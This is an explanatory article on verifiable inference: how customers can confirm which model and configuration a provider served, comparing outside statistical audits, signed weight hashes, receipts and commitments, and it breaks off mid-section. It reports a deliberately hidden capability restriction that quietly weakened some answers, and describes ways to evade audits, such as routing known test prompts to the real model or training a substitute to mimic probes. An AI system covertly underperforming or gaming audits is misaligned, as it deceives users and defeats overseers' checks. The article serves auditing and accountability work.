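# Proving which AI model answered: signed hashes, hardware attestation and verifiable inference compared with outside testing

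## What can a user not see behind an API, and what would a proof have to say?

Verifiable inference is a set of methods that let a company running a language model show its users which model produced an answer, and under what settings. "Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Few people run large models on their own machines. Most send text to a company through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and get back text with the name of a model attached. That company is the provider, whether it developed the model or only hosts it.

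An API normally gives users no proof that the model it names produced the answer. Outsiders can send prompts and test statistically whether the answers look like that model's. With verifiable inference, the provider supplies evidence, such as a signed fingerprint of the model file, a report from protected hardware, a mathematical proof of the computation, or a rerun of part of it.

### One request

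Suppose a developer sends "Hello, Claude" to Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. According to the sample responses in *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the API returns an identifier, the text of the answer, a field that names the model, the reason the text stopped, and a count of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and providers bill by the token.

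The provider fills in every one of those fields. The developer does not see which file the server loaded, how many bits it used for each number, what instructions the provider placed ahead of "Hello, Claude", what rule the software used to pick each word, or whether the answer came from a cache. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the interface the customer's "only window" on what the provider served and charged. Of the 120 studies it reviewed on the security of hosted models, 44.2% dealt with whether models behave as their makers intend, and only 13.3% dealt with whether customers get the service they pay for or with availability, cost and accountability.

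Most of what an API hides from a user is either the model's weights or its configuration. The weights are the billions of numbers that define a trained model, which the developer fixes in training. The configuration is everything else that shapes an answer: the numerical precision, the hidden prompt, the rule for choosing words, the amount of reasoning the model may do first, the routing between servers, and the serving software. The same weights can give noticeably worse answers under a different configuration, so confirming the weights verifies only part of the service.

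*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, lists five things a provider implicitly promises when it advertises a model: the model family, the version, the precision, the settings for generating and serving text, and the behavior of the API around the model, such as the format in which it calls outside tools. The study describes model names as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations". The name is a string of characters, so a provider that serves a different model can still return the name the customer asked for.

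### Somebody else's model, or one's own

How far a user can trust the model name depends on which model is being served and by whom. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but running a large one can take more hardware than most users have. The smallest recommended installation for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes 16 high-end processors, according to the deployment guide that Wu and colleagues cite. Most users therefore rent the model from an outside host. The host did not make the model and competes with other hosts on price, which gives it a reason to save money at the expense of quality. But because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the original and compare its outputs with the host's.

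A closed-weight model offers no such comparison. Only the developer and its partners hold the weights, so an outsider can do little more than compare today's answers with last month's. The developer also decides what the model's name refers to. If Anthropic changes the model behind a name, it is unclear in what sense it has served the wrong one. Substitution means answering from a different model or configuration than the one advertised, so it requires a fixed definition of the advertised model. For closed models, the developer has to set that definition publicly and in advance.

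When a reseller or gateway claims to pass requests on to a well-known developer, its customers must trust both companies. Zhou and colleagues note that without extra mechanisms, customers cannot check what the gateway actually serves.

### Times when the answers changed

The best-documented case was an accident. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late in the month and found three bugs, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

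One was a routing error. From August 5, it sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 sharply increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there. Another bug, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of English text. The last bug, in the code that selects tokens, triggered a hidden compiler fault that could drop the most probable token.

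*Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on Anthropic's status page, announced on September 12 that the company had found the causes and introduced fixes. The full account followed on September 17, six weeks after the routing error began. Anthropic attributed all of the problems to error and said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail makes that easy to believe, since inserting Thai text into answers would not save money. Still, a customer in August could not tell a bug from a cheaper model, and the assurance is another claim by the provider. Nothing in the account suggests that the weights changed.

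The evidence on hosts of open-weight models comes from Moonshot AI. The company began publishing comparisons of hosts because customers choose them for speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users saw odd benchmark scores after the release of a version called K2 Thinking. Moonshot traced a significant portion of these to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly the software picks among likely tokens, and made its own API enforce the right ones. It then found a large gap on one benchmark between its own service and an outside host's, tested various other hosts, and concluded that such gaps were widespread.

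Most of this looks like error too, though Moonshot does not explain every gap, and it sells access to K2 in competition with the hosts it grades. The causes can be very small. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer tried to match Moonshot's results on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The developer advised readers to use only copies of K2 with a recent chat template, the text that marks who is speaking. A host could have exactly the right weights and still get tool calls wrong because of an old template.

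Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the programming tool in March and April 2026, which involved both decisions and mistakes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen, and it announced the change in a dialog box. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn and made Claude forgetful. On April 16, it added an instruction to the hidden prompt that capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic did not expect this to do harm, but one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. As far as Anthropic's account goes, the weights behind the model's name stayed the same throughout, and the API was unaffected.

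The restriction in Fable 5 was intentional from the start. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, described a restriction on requests for help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026) copied the passage to his blog the next day. Anthropic's other safeguards visibly refuse a request or hand it to another model, but this restriction would "not be visible to the user". It would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, by using steering vectors (a fixed push added to the model's internal numbers as it runs) or by fine-tuning a small set of extra weights.

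Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the passage sat in a 319-page document and that Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company had technically told the public, but it would not have told the person who received a weakened answer. Researchers were furious. Anthropic apologized, said it had made the wrong tradeoff, and promised to make the safeguards visible. The June 11 changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that an earlier version had described the initial safeguards. The developer documentation now lists this kind of request among the categories for which the API can return an open refusal.

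### Seven ways to save money

What would a provider do if it did want to cheat? Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a November 2026 proposal for proofs about closed models, lists seven substitutions that cut costs:

1. **Another model.** A smaller or older model answers, or a distilled one (a small model that its makers trained to imitate a large one). The provider may do this only when load is high.
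2. **Quantization.** The provider stores or computes the numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter.
3. **Pruning.** The software skips some of the model's layers, or uses fewer of the specialized sub-networks, called experts, that many large models contain.
4. **Context truncation.** The model gets only part of a long conversation or document, and the customer does not learn which part.
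5. **Hidden configuration.** The provider shortens the hidden prompt or lowers the reasoning effort.
6. **Unchecked drafts.** In speculative decoding a small, fast model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. A cheating provider leaves out the check.
7. **Replay.** The customer receives a stored answer to the same or a similar earlier request.

Song argues that the visible text alone will not reveal any of these if the provider does it rarely enough.

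Most of the documented incidents do not match this list. The 2025 bugs did not save Anthropic money. The hidden limits on Fable 5 enforced a policy and had no obvious effect on cost. Only the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code matches an entry, and Anthropic announced it. A customer who wants to know what produced an answer therefore needs evidence that covers mistakes and policy as well as the profitable cheats a provider might be tempted by.

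### The tools, in plain words

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so two people can check whether their copies of a huge file match by comparing a few dozen characters. A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't show that the message is true. Song dismisses signed receipts from providers for that reason, calling a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

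A commitment is a published value that fixes some secret data, such as a model's weights. Nobody can read the data from the value, and the provider cannot later claim that it committed to different data. The developer of a closed model could therefore use a commitment to tie the model's name to specific weights without releasing them.

Trusted hardware, or a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or tamper with, if it works as designed. As software loads, the hardware records a hash of it, called a measurement. In a step called attestation, the chip signs these measurements with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote user who relies on that signature is trusting the chip maker instead of the provider.

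A zero-knowledge proof also removes the need to trust the chip maker. It shows that someone ran a computation correctly while revealing nothing about the secret inputs, which for a closed model would be the weights and the hidden prompt.

Running the model again and comparing the text would be a simpler check, but numerical nondeterminism makes it unreliable. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two ones first gives a total of 258. The order of additions can vary with the chip and the number of users sharing it. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and that can change all the text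 after it.

Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Its postmortem describes two steps of the same program that ran at different precision, 16 bits and 32, and gave different results for which token was most probable, so the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. An honest provider's answers therefore vary a little. A check that compares numbers has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest provider can exploit.

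### A complete statement about one answer

A customer would want proof that the provider ran a specific set of weights just now, at a specific precision, with a specific hidden prompt and sampling rule, on the customer's request, and that this run produced the response the customer received.

Every part of the statement is needed. Without the precision, a provider could compress the model after publishing its fingerprint. Without the hidden prompt, it could add an instruction to be brief, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. The sampling rule must specify how the software picks a token and where its random numbers come from, because a provider free to choose the random numbers could generate several answers and send whichever suited it. Without the request, the provider could attach a valid proof about an easy question to the answer to a hard one. Without the response, it could run the right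 model and send text from another. The word "now" prevents the provider from reusing an old proof. In Song's design, the customer's request includes a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that no old proof fits a new request.

The committed configuration in Song's formal version has fourteen components, compared with five in the list that Wu and colleagues use. The fourteen include the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the templates, the stopping rule and the permitted rounding error. The proof has to show that the provider holds a full record of a computation that follows this configuration and leads from this request to this response. It does not show which chip ran the computation. Song argues that producing such a record costs at least as much as serving the request honestly, so a provider would save nothing by doing this afterwards.

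Song's statement allows some of the computation to be faulty and some tokens to break the sampling rule, as long as each share stays below a public limit. These limits suit the catalog of cheats, which have to skip a lot of work to save much money. They suit the Fable 5 case less well, because a steering vector added at a single layer could spoil the answer while probably disturbing too small a share of the computation to cross the limit.

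A proof of this kind shows that the provider kept to its commitment, but the customer still can't see the configuration the provider committed to. If Anthropic had committed to a configuration for Fable 5 that included the rule for weakening certain answers, every weakened answer could have come with a valid proof. The commitment does guarantee that the rule stays the same until the provider publishes a new commitment. Someone who can inspect the configuration, such as an auditor, would have to judge whether the rule is acceptable.

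A statement about one answer also differs in kind from a statement about a service. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity by comparing distributions. M(x) is the distribution of answers that the promised model would give to request x, and S(x) is the distribution that the service gives. The distance between them must stay small for every request in the workload, D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε, and the charge must equal the published price for the usage. Outside testing suits a claim about distributions because testers can collect many answers and compare them with a reference. But no single answer can violate such a claim. A lawyer or doctor who wants to know what produced the paragraph on the screen needs a statement about that answer, and only evidence tied to that response can supply it. The price condition has no counterpart in the everyday version above and would need its own part of the proof,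 because a provider could run the right model faithfully and still overcount the hidden reasoning tokens.

### When "the model" is several models

Commercial services often involve more than one model in handling a request. In Anthropic's fallback system, for example, a safety classifier, which is a separate model that screens requests, may decline a request meant for Fable 5. A developer can ask the API to retry such a request on another Claude model. The response then names the model that wrote the returned message, and a marker in the text records the handoff and the reason for it. By default, Anthropic chooses the substitute based on the type of refusal, and it does not publish that routing in its list of models.

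If the classifier stops a model while its answer is streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so the start of the stream names a model that did not finish the answer. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns straight to the fallback model. Those responses have no handoff marker because no model declined the turn, and the developer has to check the model field and the usage record to notice the switch. In the consumer apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered.

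This is about as open as labelling gets, but users still have to take the provider's word for all of it. To turn the labels into evidence, each model would need its own commitment, and a proof would also have to show that the classifier declined, that the routing rule selected this substitute, and that the substitute received the text the first model had written.

The routing rule matters most when a company sells a router that picks a suitable model for each question. An answer from a cheap model is then not a substitution, because the customer paid for the router's choice as well as the answer. The customer needs proof that the router followed its advertised rule and did not secretly favor the cheap model at busy times. Proof that the cheap model ran correctly would not show this.

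Reasoning summaries raise a similar difficulty. Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers such as OpenAI and Google hide the reasoning and show a summary instead. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose watermarking that summary with a secret bias in word choice that an auditor can test for. They acknowledge that if separate pipelines write the summary and the answer, the watermark verifies only the summary. A provider could then keep the right model for summaries and use a cheaper one for answers.

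The first version of FlashProve-Next leaves out summaries, outside classifiers and the automatic shortening of long conversations, but Song suggests that each could have its own commitment. If a classifier interrupts one model, a second model finishes the text and a third condenses the reasoning, the answer would need five commitments, one each for the classifier and the three models and one for the rule that joined them.

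## How much can outside testing establish?

Anyone with an API account can test a provider from outside without its agreement or knowledge. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defenses for hosted models and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to use any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. Most customers therefore have to rely on testing today, and a proof is worthwhile only where it establishes something that testing can't.

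### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test an API by comparing two samples of answers. The tester collects one sample by running the published weights on a trusted machine, and the other by sending the same prompts to the API with the same settings. If the API serves the same model, both samples come from the same distribution.

Language models rarely write the same paragraph twice, so a test that counted identical answers would need a huge number of them. Gao and colleagues instead take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. Call this count k. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, is then

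MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(r, a)]

where r and r′ are two answers from the reference, a and a′ are two from the API, and E is the average over many pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree in 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree in only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the models were the same, the cross pairs would also agree in 12 positions and the MMD would be zero. Chance produces some gap even between identical models, so the tester repeatedly draws both samples from the reference to see how large the gap gets when there is nothing to find. The API fails if its gap would be rare under those conditions.

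In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues gave models 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages and asked them to continue each for up to 50 tokens. They compared five Llama and Mistral models with quantized or watermarked copies. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the probability that it flags a real difference) was 77.4%. They set the false-alarm rate (the probability that it flags an identical model) at 5%. The test had much less power against 16-bit copies of the 32-bit originals, which matters little because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision.

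The test detected almost every model swap, even when it could compare only characters, not tokens. The exceptions were swaps within the same model family. It distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time, and a provider that substituted the 8B model for the 70B would be running a model about a ninth of the size.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. An endpoint could pass by matching either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. In one example, three continuations from Perplexity all cited the same publisher and year, while those from the reference weights varied. Less random sampling could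 have caused that even with the right weights, and the test can't distinguish a change in sampling from a change in weights.

Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies to disclose an optimization that could alter answers, in its case quantization. Liang co-founded the company, which did not know about the research before publication, according to the paper's disclosure.

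### When only some answers come from another model

These experiments assume that every answer comes from the substitute. A provider that wanted to avoid detection would mix.

If a provider picks a share s of requests at random and answers them with another model, it follows from the definition of MMD that the MMD shrinks to s² times its value under full substitution. At 20%, the MMD is only 4% of that value, so the tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution as reliably, or more than 6,000 where 250 had been enough.

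Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when the provider substituted only about 20% of answers, the test's power fell to 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it flagged the cheating provider no more often than it would have flagged an honest one. That result holds for a fixed number of queries, and a tester could buy more. An audit costing 25 times as much as Gao's most expensive one would still be only about $23.

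The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Anthropic's routing error in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which would have cut the signal to less than a ten-thousandth of its full size. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, less than 3% of the signal would have remained. Because the routing was sticky, requests were not misrouted independently, so a tester might have reached a wrong server and seen the problem clearly, or missed it entirely.

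Cai and colleagues also tried simpler methods. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a quantized copy, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name does not reveal its size, version or precision. They also switched off random sampling, so that the software always picks the most probable token and the same model should give the same text, but found no exact matches over 100 queries. Numerical nondeterminism can cause such mismatches, so they are not evidence of cheating.

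With each token, some APIs return its log probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) and those of a few alternatives. One such list can reveal what a tester would otherwise have to estimate from many sampled answers. The first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai and colleagues, treats log probabilities as stronger evidence where they are available. Often they are not, and a dishonest provider could make them up. The abstract of the paper's later version, on the NeurIPS conference site, concludes that nondeterminism defeats log-probability methods too, and calls all software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". That is fair for subtle or partial substitution, but too strong for a complete swap between unrelated models, which Gao's test caught almost every time.

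### One question, one answer

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test meant to be hard for a cheating provider to detect. Gao's method sends each prompt several times, which looks unusual in a request log. Zhu and colleagues instead send 100 ordinary user prompts, once each.

For every prompt, the tester also generates 100 answers on a local copy of the real model and gives each answer a score. At each step, the local model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used. An answer made up mostly of likely tokens scores low. The tester then checks where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones when they are ordered by score. If the API runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from that model, so it is equally likely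 to land at any position in the order. Over 100 prompts, the positions should then be spread evenly, and a statistical test checks whether they are.

To measure resistance to mixing, Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over every share of substituted answers from 0 to 100%. The results for quantized copies were:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
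| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test does better on the 4-bit copies, though only slightly on Llama. Neither test reliably detects the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, where the rank-based score equals the false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions are much easier to detect. The rank-based test averaged between 0.858 and 0.895 when the researchers added prompts that push a model to ignore its safety rules.

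The method saves only on API calls. A hundred paid calls require 10,000 local generations, and the largest model in these experiments had 11 billion parameters. To test Kimi K2, a tester would first have to find 16 processors to run it on, and that requirement is what made renting attractive. The result also still applies to the service as a whole. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, points out that both tests check consistency with a model's distribution and do not tie an answer to a particular random seed.

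### Six hosts out of six

The Tencent study by Wu and colleagues, published in August 2026, removes the need for a local copy of the model. It uses the official API of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, as its reference. That API returns log probabilities, but the hosts under test only have to return text. This allowed the study to test more hosts, since only three of its seven endpoints, including DeepSeek's own, supplied log probabilities.

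The testers send 12 fixed prompts repeatedly, 600 one-token requests in all, and count how often each possible answer comes back. They compare these frequencies with DeepSeek's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored −0.0007 after a correction for chance. All six outside hosts failed, with scores between 0.1185 and 0.5704. The lowest of the six scores came from an endpoint of the company DeepInfra that the study lists as running at 8-bit precision.

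The results do not prove that all six hosts cheat. The only endpoint that passed was the one that supplied the reference, and the study had no outside control host known to run the right model properly. Such a host might also have failed. Wu and colleagues say their results cannot identify a changed model, precision or serving policy.

A second part of the study looks for occasional problems that an average would hide. Each host generates 20 sequences of 500 tokens, and the testers measure how far each sequence departs from what is typical of DeepSeek's model. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of all seven endpoints but the second-largest extreme deviation. DigitalOcean had the largest extreme deviation, and its success rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks fell from 82.6% on the tasks with the least model output to 13.6% on those with the most. But long tasks tend to be harder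 for any host, and DigitalOcean's gap from the comparison did not grow steadily with length. The link between rare deviations and failed tasks is still only a plausible guess.

### Nothing to compare with

All of these tests need a trusted reference, which an outsider doesn't have for a closed model. A tester can still use Gao's method to compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. According to Wu and colleagues' review of related work, newer methods do this more cheaply. One tracks the log probability of a single output token, and another, called B3IT, needs only the output tokens.

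Comparing a model's later answers with an earlier sample can show that something changed, but not that the first sample came from the advertised model. If a developer had served a quantized copy since launch day, the tester would be comparing the copy with itself, and it would always pass. The hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5 was part of the original release, so there was no earlier, unrestricted version to compare it with. A tester who didn't ask about building language models would probably never have encountered the restriction.

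The watermarked reasoning summaries proposed by Zhang and colleagues supply the missing reference. Before launch, an auditor gets access to each model, assigns it a secret set of vocabulary tokens, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. Later the auditor counts the tokens in a published summary and computes Z = (C − μ)/σ, where C is the count, and μ and σ are the average and spread for genuine summaries of that length. A low Z suggests that another model wrote the summary. This method needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to give the auditor access and run the add-on. The scheme also defines a model only by family and size, so it does not count a quantized copy as a substitute, although Zhang and colleagues separately check whether the signal can reveal one.

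### Prompts that give the tester away

A provider can treat testers better than customers. Wu and colleagues describe the simplest way to do this, which is to keep a list of known test prompts, send those to the real model, and send everything else to a cheap one. This works perfectly against a fixed public test. Secret prompts work until somebody leaks them or the provider notices the pattern. Adding a fresh random number to each prompt stops the provider from storing answers in advance, but the provider may still recognize the request as a test.

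Sending ordinary prompts once each is the best available way to disguise a test, which gives the rank-based test a real advantage. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows the method. They suggest that such a provider could use the real model only for prompts where the substitute's ranks would look unusual. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 attack called GhostPrint, which trains a substitute to imitate the real model's behavior on a limited set of probes.

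### What a failed test means

Zhu and colleagues also found a false accusation. The MMD test flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in 100% of trials, while the rank-based test flagged it in 18.8%. The MMD figure was so high because Hugging Face's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the count of matches. Restoring the space lowered the MMD figure to 21.1%. The MMD test also flagged the same Llama model on a different Nvidia processor in 14.2% of trials, well above the intended 5%.

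More data does not solve this, because the tests check whether two distributions are exactly equal, and those of two honest installations rarely are. A tester who collects thousands of extra answers to catch a provider that cheats 20% of the time also becomes more likely to flag a harmless difference in rounding. Accepting a range of honest configurations, as Gao and colleagues did with two precisions, reduces false alarms but lets more real substitutions through.

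For a customer, though, a failed test can be useful without revealing the cause. The wrong decoding settings that Moonshot found made answers worse whatever the weights were. Outside testing can detect a fault like this, or an undisclosed prompt, even when the provider doesn't know about it, if it affects enough of the answers the tester sees. But a large deviation doesn't always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between MMD and differences in accuracy (R² = 0.392), so a customer who wants to know whether the answers got worse has to measure that separately.

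## What does a signed hash of the weights prove?

Comparing hashes is an exact check of whether two sets of model files match. Outside tests compare only answers, and a failed test seldom reveals what changed. Software publishers have long signed hashes of their programs so that users can check a download. Model publishers have had a common format for this since June 2025, when *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set one out for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

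### From files to a signature

A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the tokenizer and various settings. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could mix genuine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid, a problem that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. OMS therefore uses one signature for the whole collection. With the tools of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the process works like this:

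1. The tool hashes every file, for example with the SHA-256 algorithm. It can cut very large files into pieces, called shards, and hash those in parallel.
2. It writes the path and hash of each file into a list called a manifest. Hashing the list in turn gives a root hash, one short value that stands for the whole model.
3. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key. The certificate soon expires, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
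4. The tool signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file next to the model.
5. Sigstore records the signing in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones.
6. A user who downloads the model checks the signature, the publisher's identity and the log entry, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat demonstrated the last step on Granite 3.2, a small IBM model. The signed copy passed verification, then failed with a signature mismatch after the demonstrator deleted one settings file.

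A flat list has a drawback. To check that one piece belongs to the model, a user needs the whole list. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four pieces with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third piece belongs to the model, a prover supplies that piece, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and the user recomputes the root. Each doubling of the number of pieces adds just one hash to the proof. A one-terabyte model cut into 1,024 pieces needs ten, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. Rekor uses a tree to prove that it contains a given entry. Trees over weights are most useful for cryptographic proofs that touch only a small part of the model and have to show that this part belongs to the published whole.

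Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it, though strictly the log only makes such a signature visible to anyone who looks. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch the log for their own identity. OMS also lets publishers sign with an ordinary key or a company certificate, neither of which requires a log entry.

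Adoption is still early. Version 1.1.1 of the tool, released in October 2025, was still current in mid-2026, and its developers label it alpha software. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), Nvidia has signed every model of its own that it published in its NGC catalog since March 2025, although Sigstore dates the adoption to July. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's trial of automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. Red Hat has its own preview build of the tool, last updated in April 2026 according to PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026).

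### Good for downloads, weak for APIs

A valid signature proves that a particular identity signed these exact files and that nobody has altered them since. Anything else in the signed statement is a claim by the signer. The Coalition for Secure AI bases its whole approach on this distinction. For example, a publisher may sign a statement that its model reached a certain benchmark score. Users first decide whether they trust the publisher, and they trust the publisher less in future if the score turns out to be false.

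Checking a signed hash works well for a hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, because the hospital performs the check and controls what happens afterwards. An API customer controls neither. A host could download and verify a signed copy of Kimi K2, then make a 4-bit version and serve that, and the signature on the original files would still be valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model as late as possible, ideally just before the software loads it from disk into memory. Sigstore has a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers. Both measures protect an honest host from a corrupted file, but a dishonest host can switch the check off, so they do not protect customers from the host.

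Anyone can copy a published hash, so a customer could instead send a fresh random number and ask the host to return a hash of that number together with the weights. A correct reply would show that the host, or someone helping it, can read the original files now. But storing Kimi K2 on a disk costs very little compared with running it on 16 processors, so a cheating host could keep the real model for these challenges and answer customers' prompts with another. Ruling this out takes evidence about the run itself, such as a hardware measurement taken as the weights load, or a cryptographic proof that the computation used them.

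### Signed receipts

A provider could also sign a receipt for every response. The receipt would contain hashes of the request and the answer, the root hash of the model, a hash of the configuration, the time, and a random number from the customer. Signing a few hundred bytes takes almost no computation compared with running a large model.

A receipt still comes from the provider whose claim is in doubt, as Song objects, and it adds no evidence about which model ran. But it helps the customer in a dispute. Today, a customer who complains has only a model name in a text file, and the provider can reply that the customer edited it. If the provider has signed a receipt, it cannot plausibly deny having made the claim, unless someone stole its signing key.

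If a model's weights are open, a tester who knows the full prompt can check a receipt by running the named weights over the text and seeing how probable each token was. Many sampling rules forbid unlikely tokens, so an answer full of forbidden tokens contradicts the receipt, even allowing for rounding. If the company had substituted a similar model, that model would often choose permitted tokens, in which case one answer would not show that the receipt was false. The tester could instead collect many receipts and apply a test like Gao's to the signed answers. If the weights are closed, the evidence would have to come from inside the company, through its server records, a former employee or a court order.

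Receipts would deter a large company more than a small reseller, because a reseller with no reputation can escape the loss of trust by closing down and reopening under another name.

Whether a receipt can reveal an accident depends on which part of the system writes it. When Anthropic's routing error sent Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs, a receipt from the front end would probably have recorded the intended configuration, while one from the server that produced the answer could have recorded the configuration actually used. Anthropic, or a customer comparing receipts, might then have found the mistake sooner.

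### One model, many hashes

Even an accurate receipt is of little use if the customer does not know which hashes count as the advertised model. The same weights can have many different hashes. For example, Hugging Face does not accept single files above 50 GB and recommends pieces of around 20 GB, according to Red Hat. A publisher with a 60 GB file must therefore split it before uploading, which changes the file hashes but not the weights. Converting the model to another file format or splitting it into separate files for several chips has the same effect.

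One solution would be to hash the tensors, the arrays of numbers inside the files, in a fixed order and format. The hash would then stay the same if the files were split differently or converted to another format. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation mentions tensors as something a tool could hash, but the library can hash only files and shards.

Quantization is harder because it changes the values of the weights. A hash cannot show that a 4-bit copy is close to the 16-bit original, since even nearly identical files have hashes that look unrelated. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants whoever quantizes, fine-tunes or distills a model to sign the result as a new product. The signer can add a provenance statement saying which model it came from and by what process. Customers have to trust the host about a conversion unless they can repeat it and compare hashes, which requires open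 weights, a published recipe and a process that always gives the same output.

Someone also has to decide whether the converted model should still go by the original's name, which the mathematics doesn't settle. Gao and colleagues accepted endpoints that matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, while Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitute. A host that openly sells an 8-bit version isn't deceiving its customers.

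The developer is the obvious choice to publish a list of accepted hashes, with the precision and format of each. Hosts could then advertise a specific entry instead of just "Kimi K2". The list would need a new entry whenever a host adopted another format or compression method. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, competes with these hosts, so it might not hurry to approve a cheaper version. An independent body could keep the list, but it would need to test whether each version was good enough.

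### Committing to weights that nobody can see

For a closed model, the developer can publish a hash as a commitment to the weights. A full manifest would give away the names and number of the files, so a single root hash is safer. Short secrets need more care. An outsider who suspects what a hidden prompt says can hash one guess after another until it matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt:

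C = H(salt, weights root, configuration)

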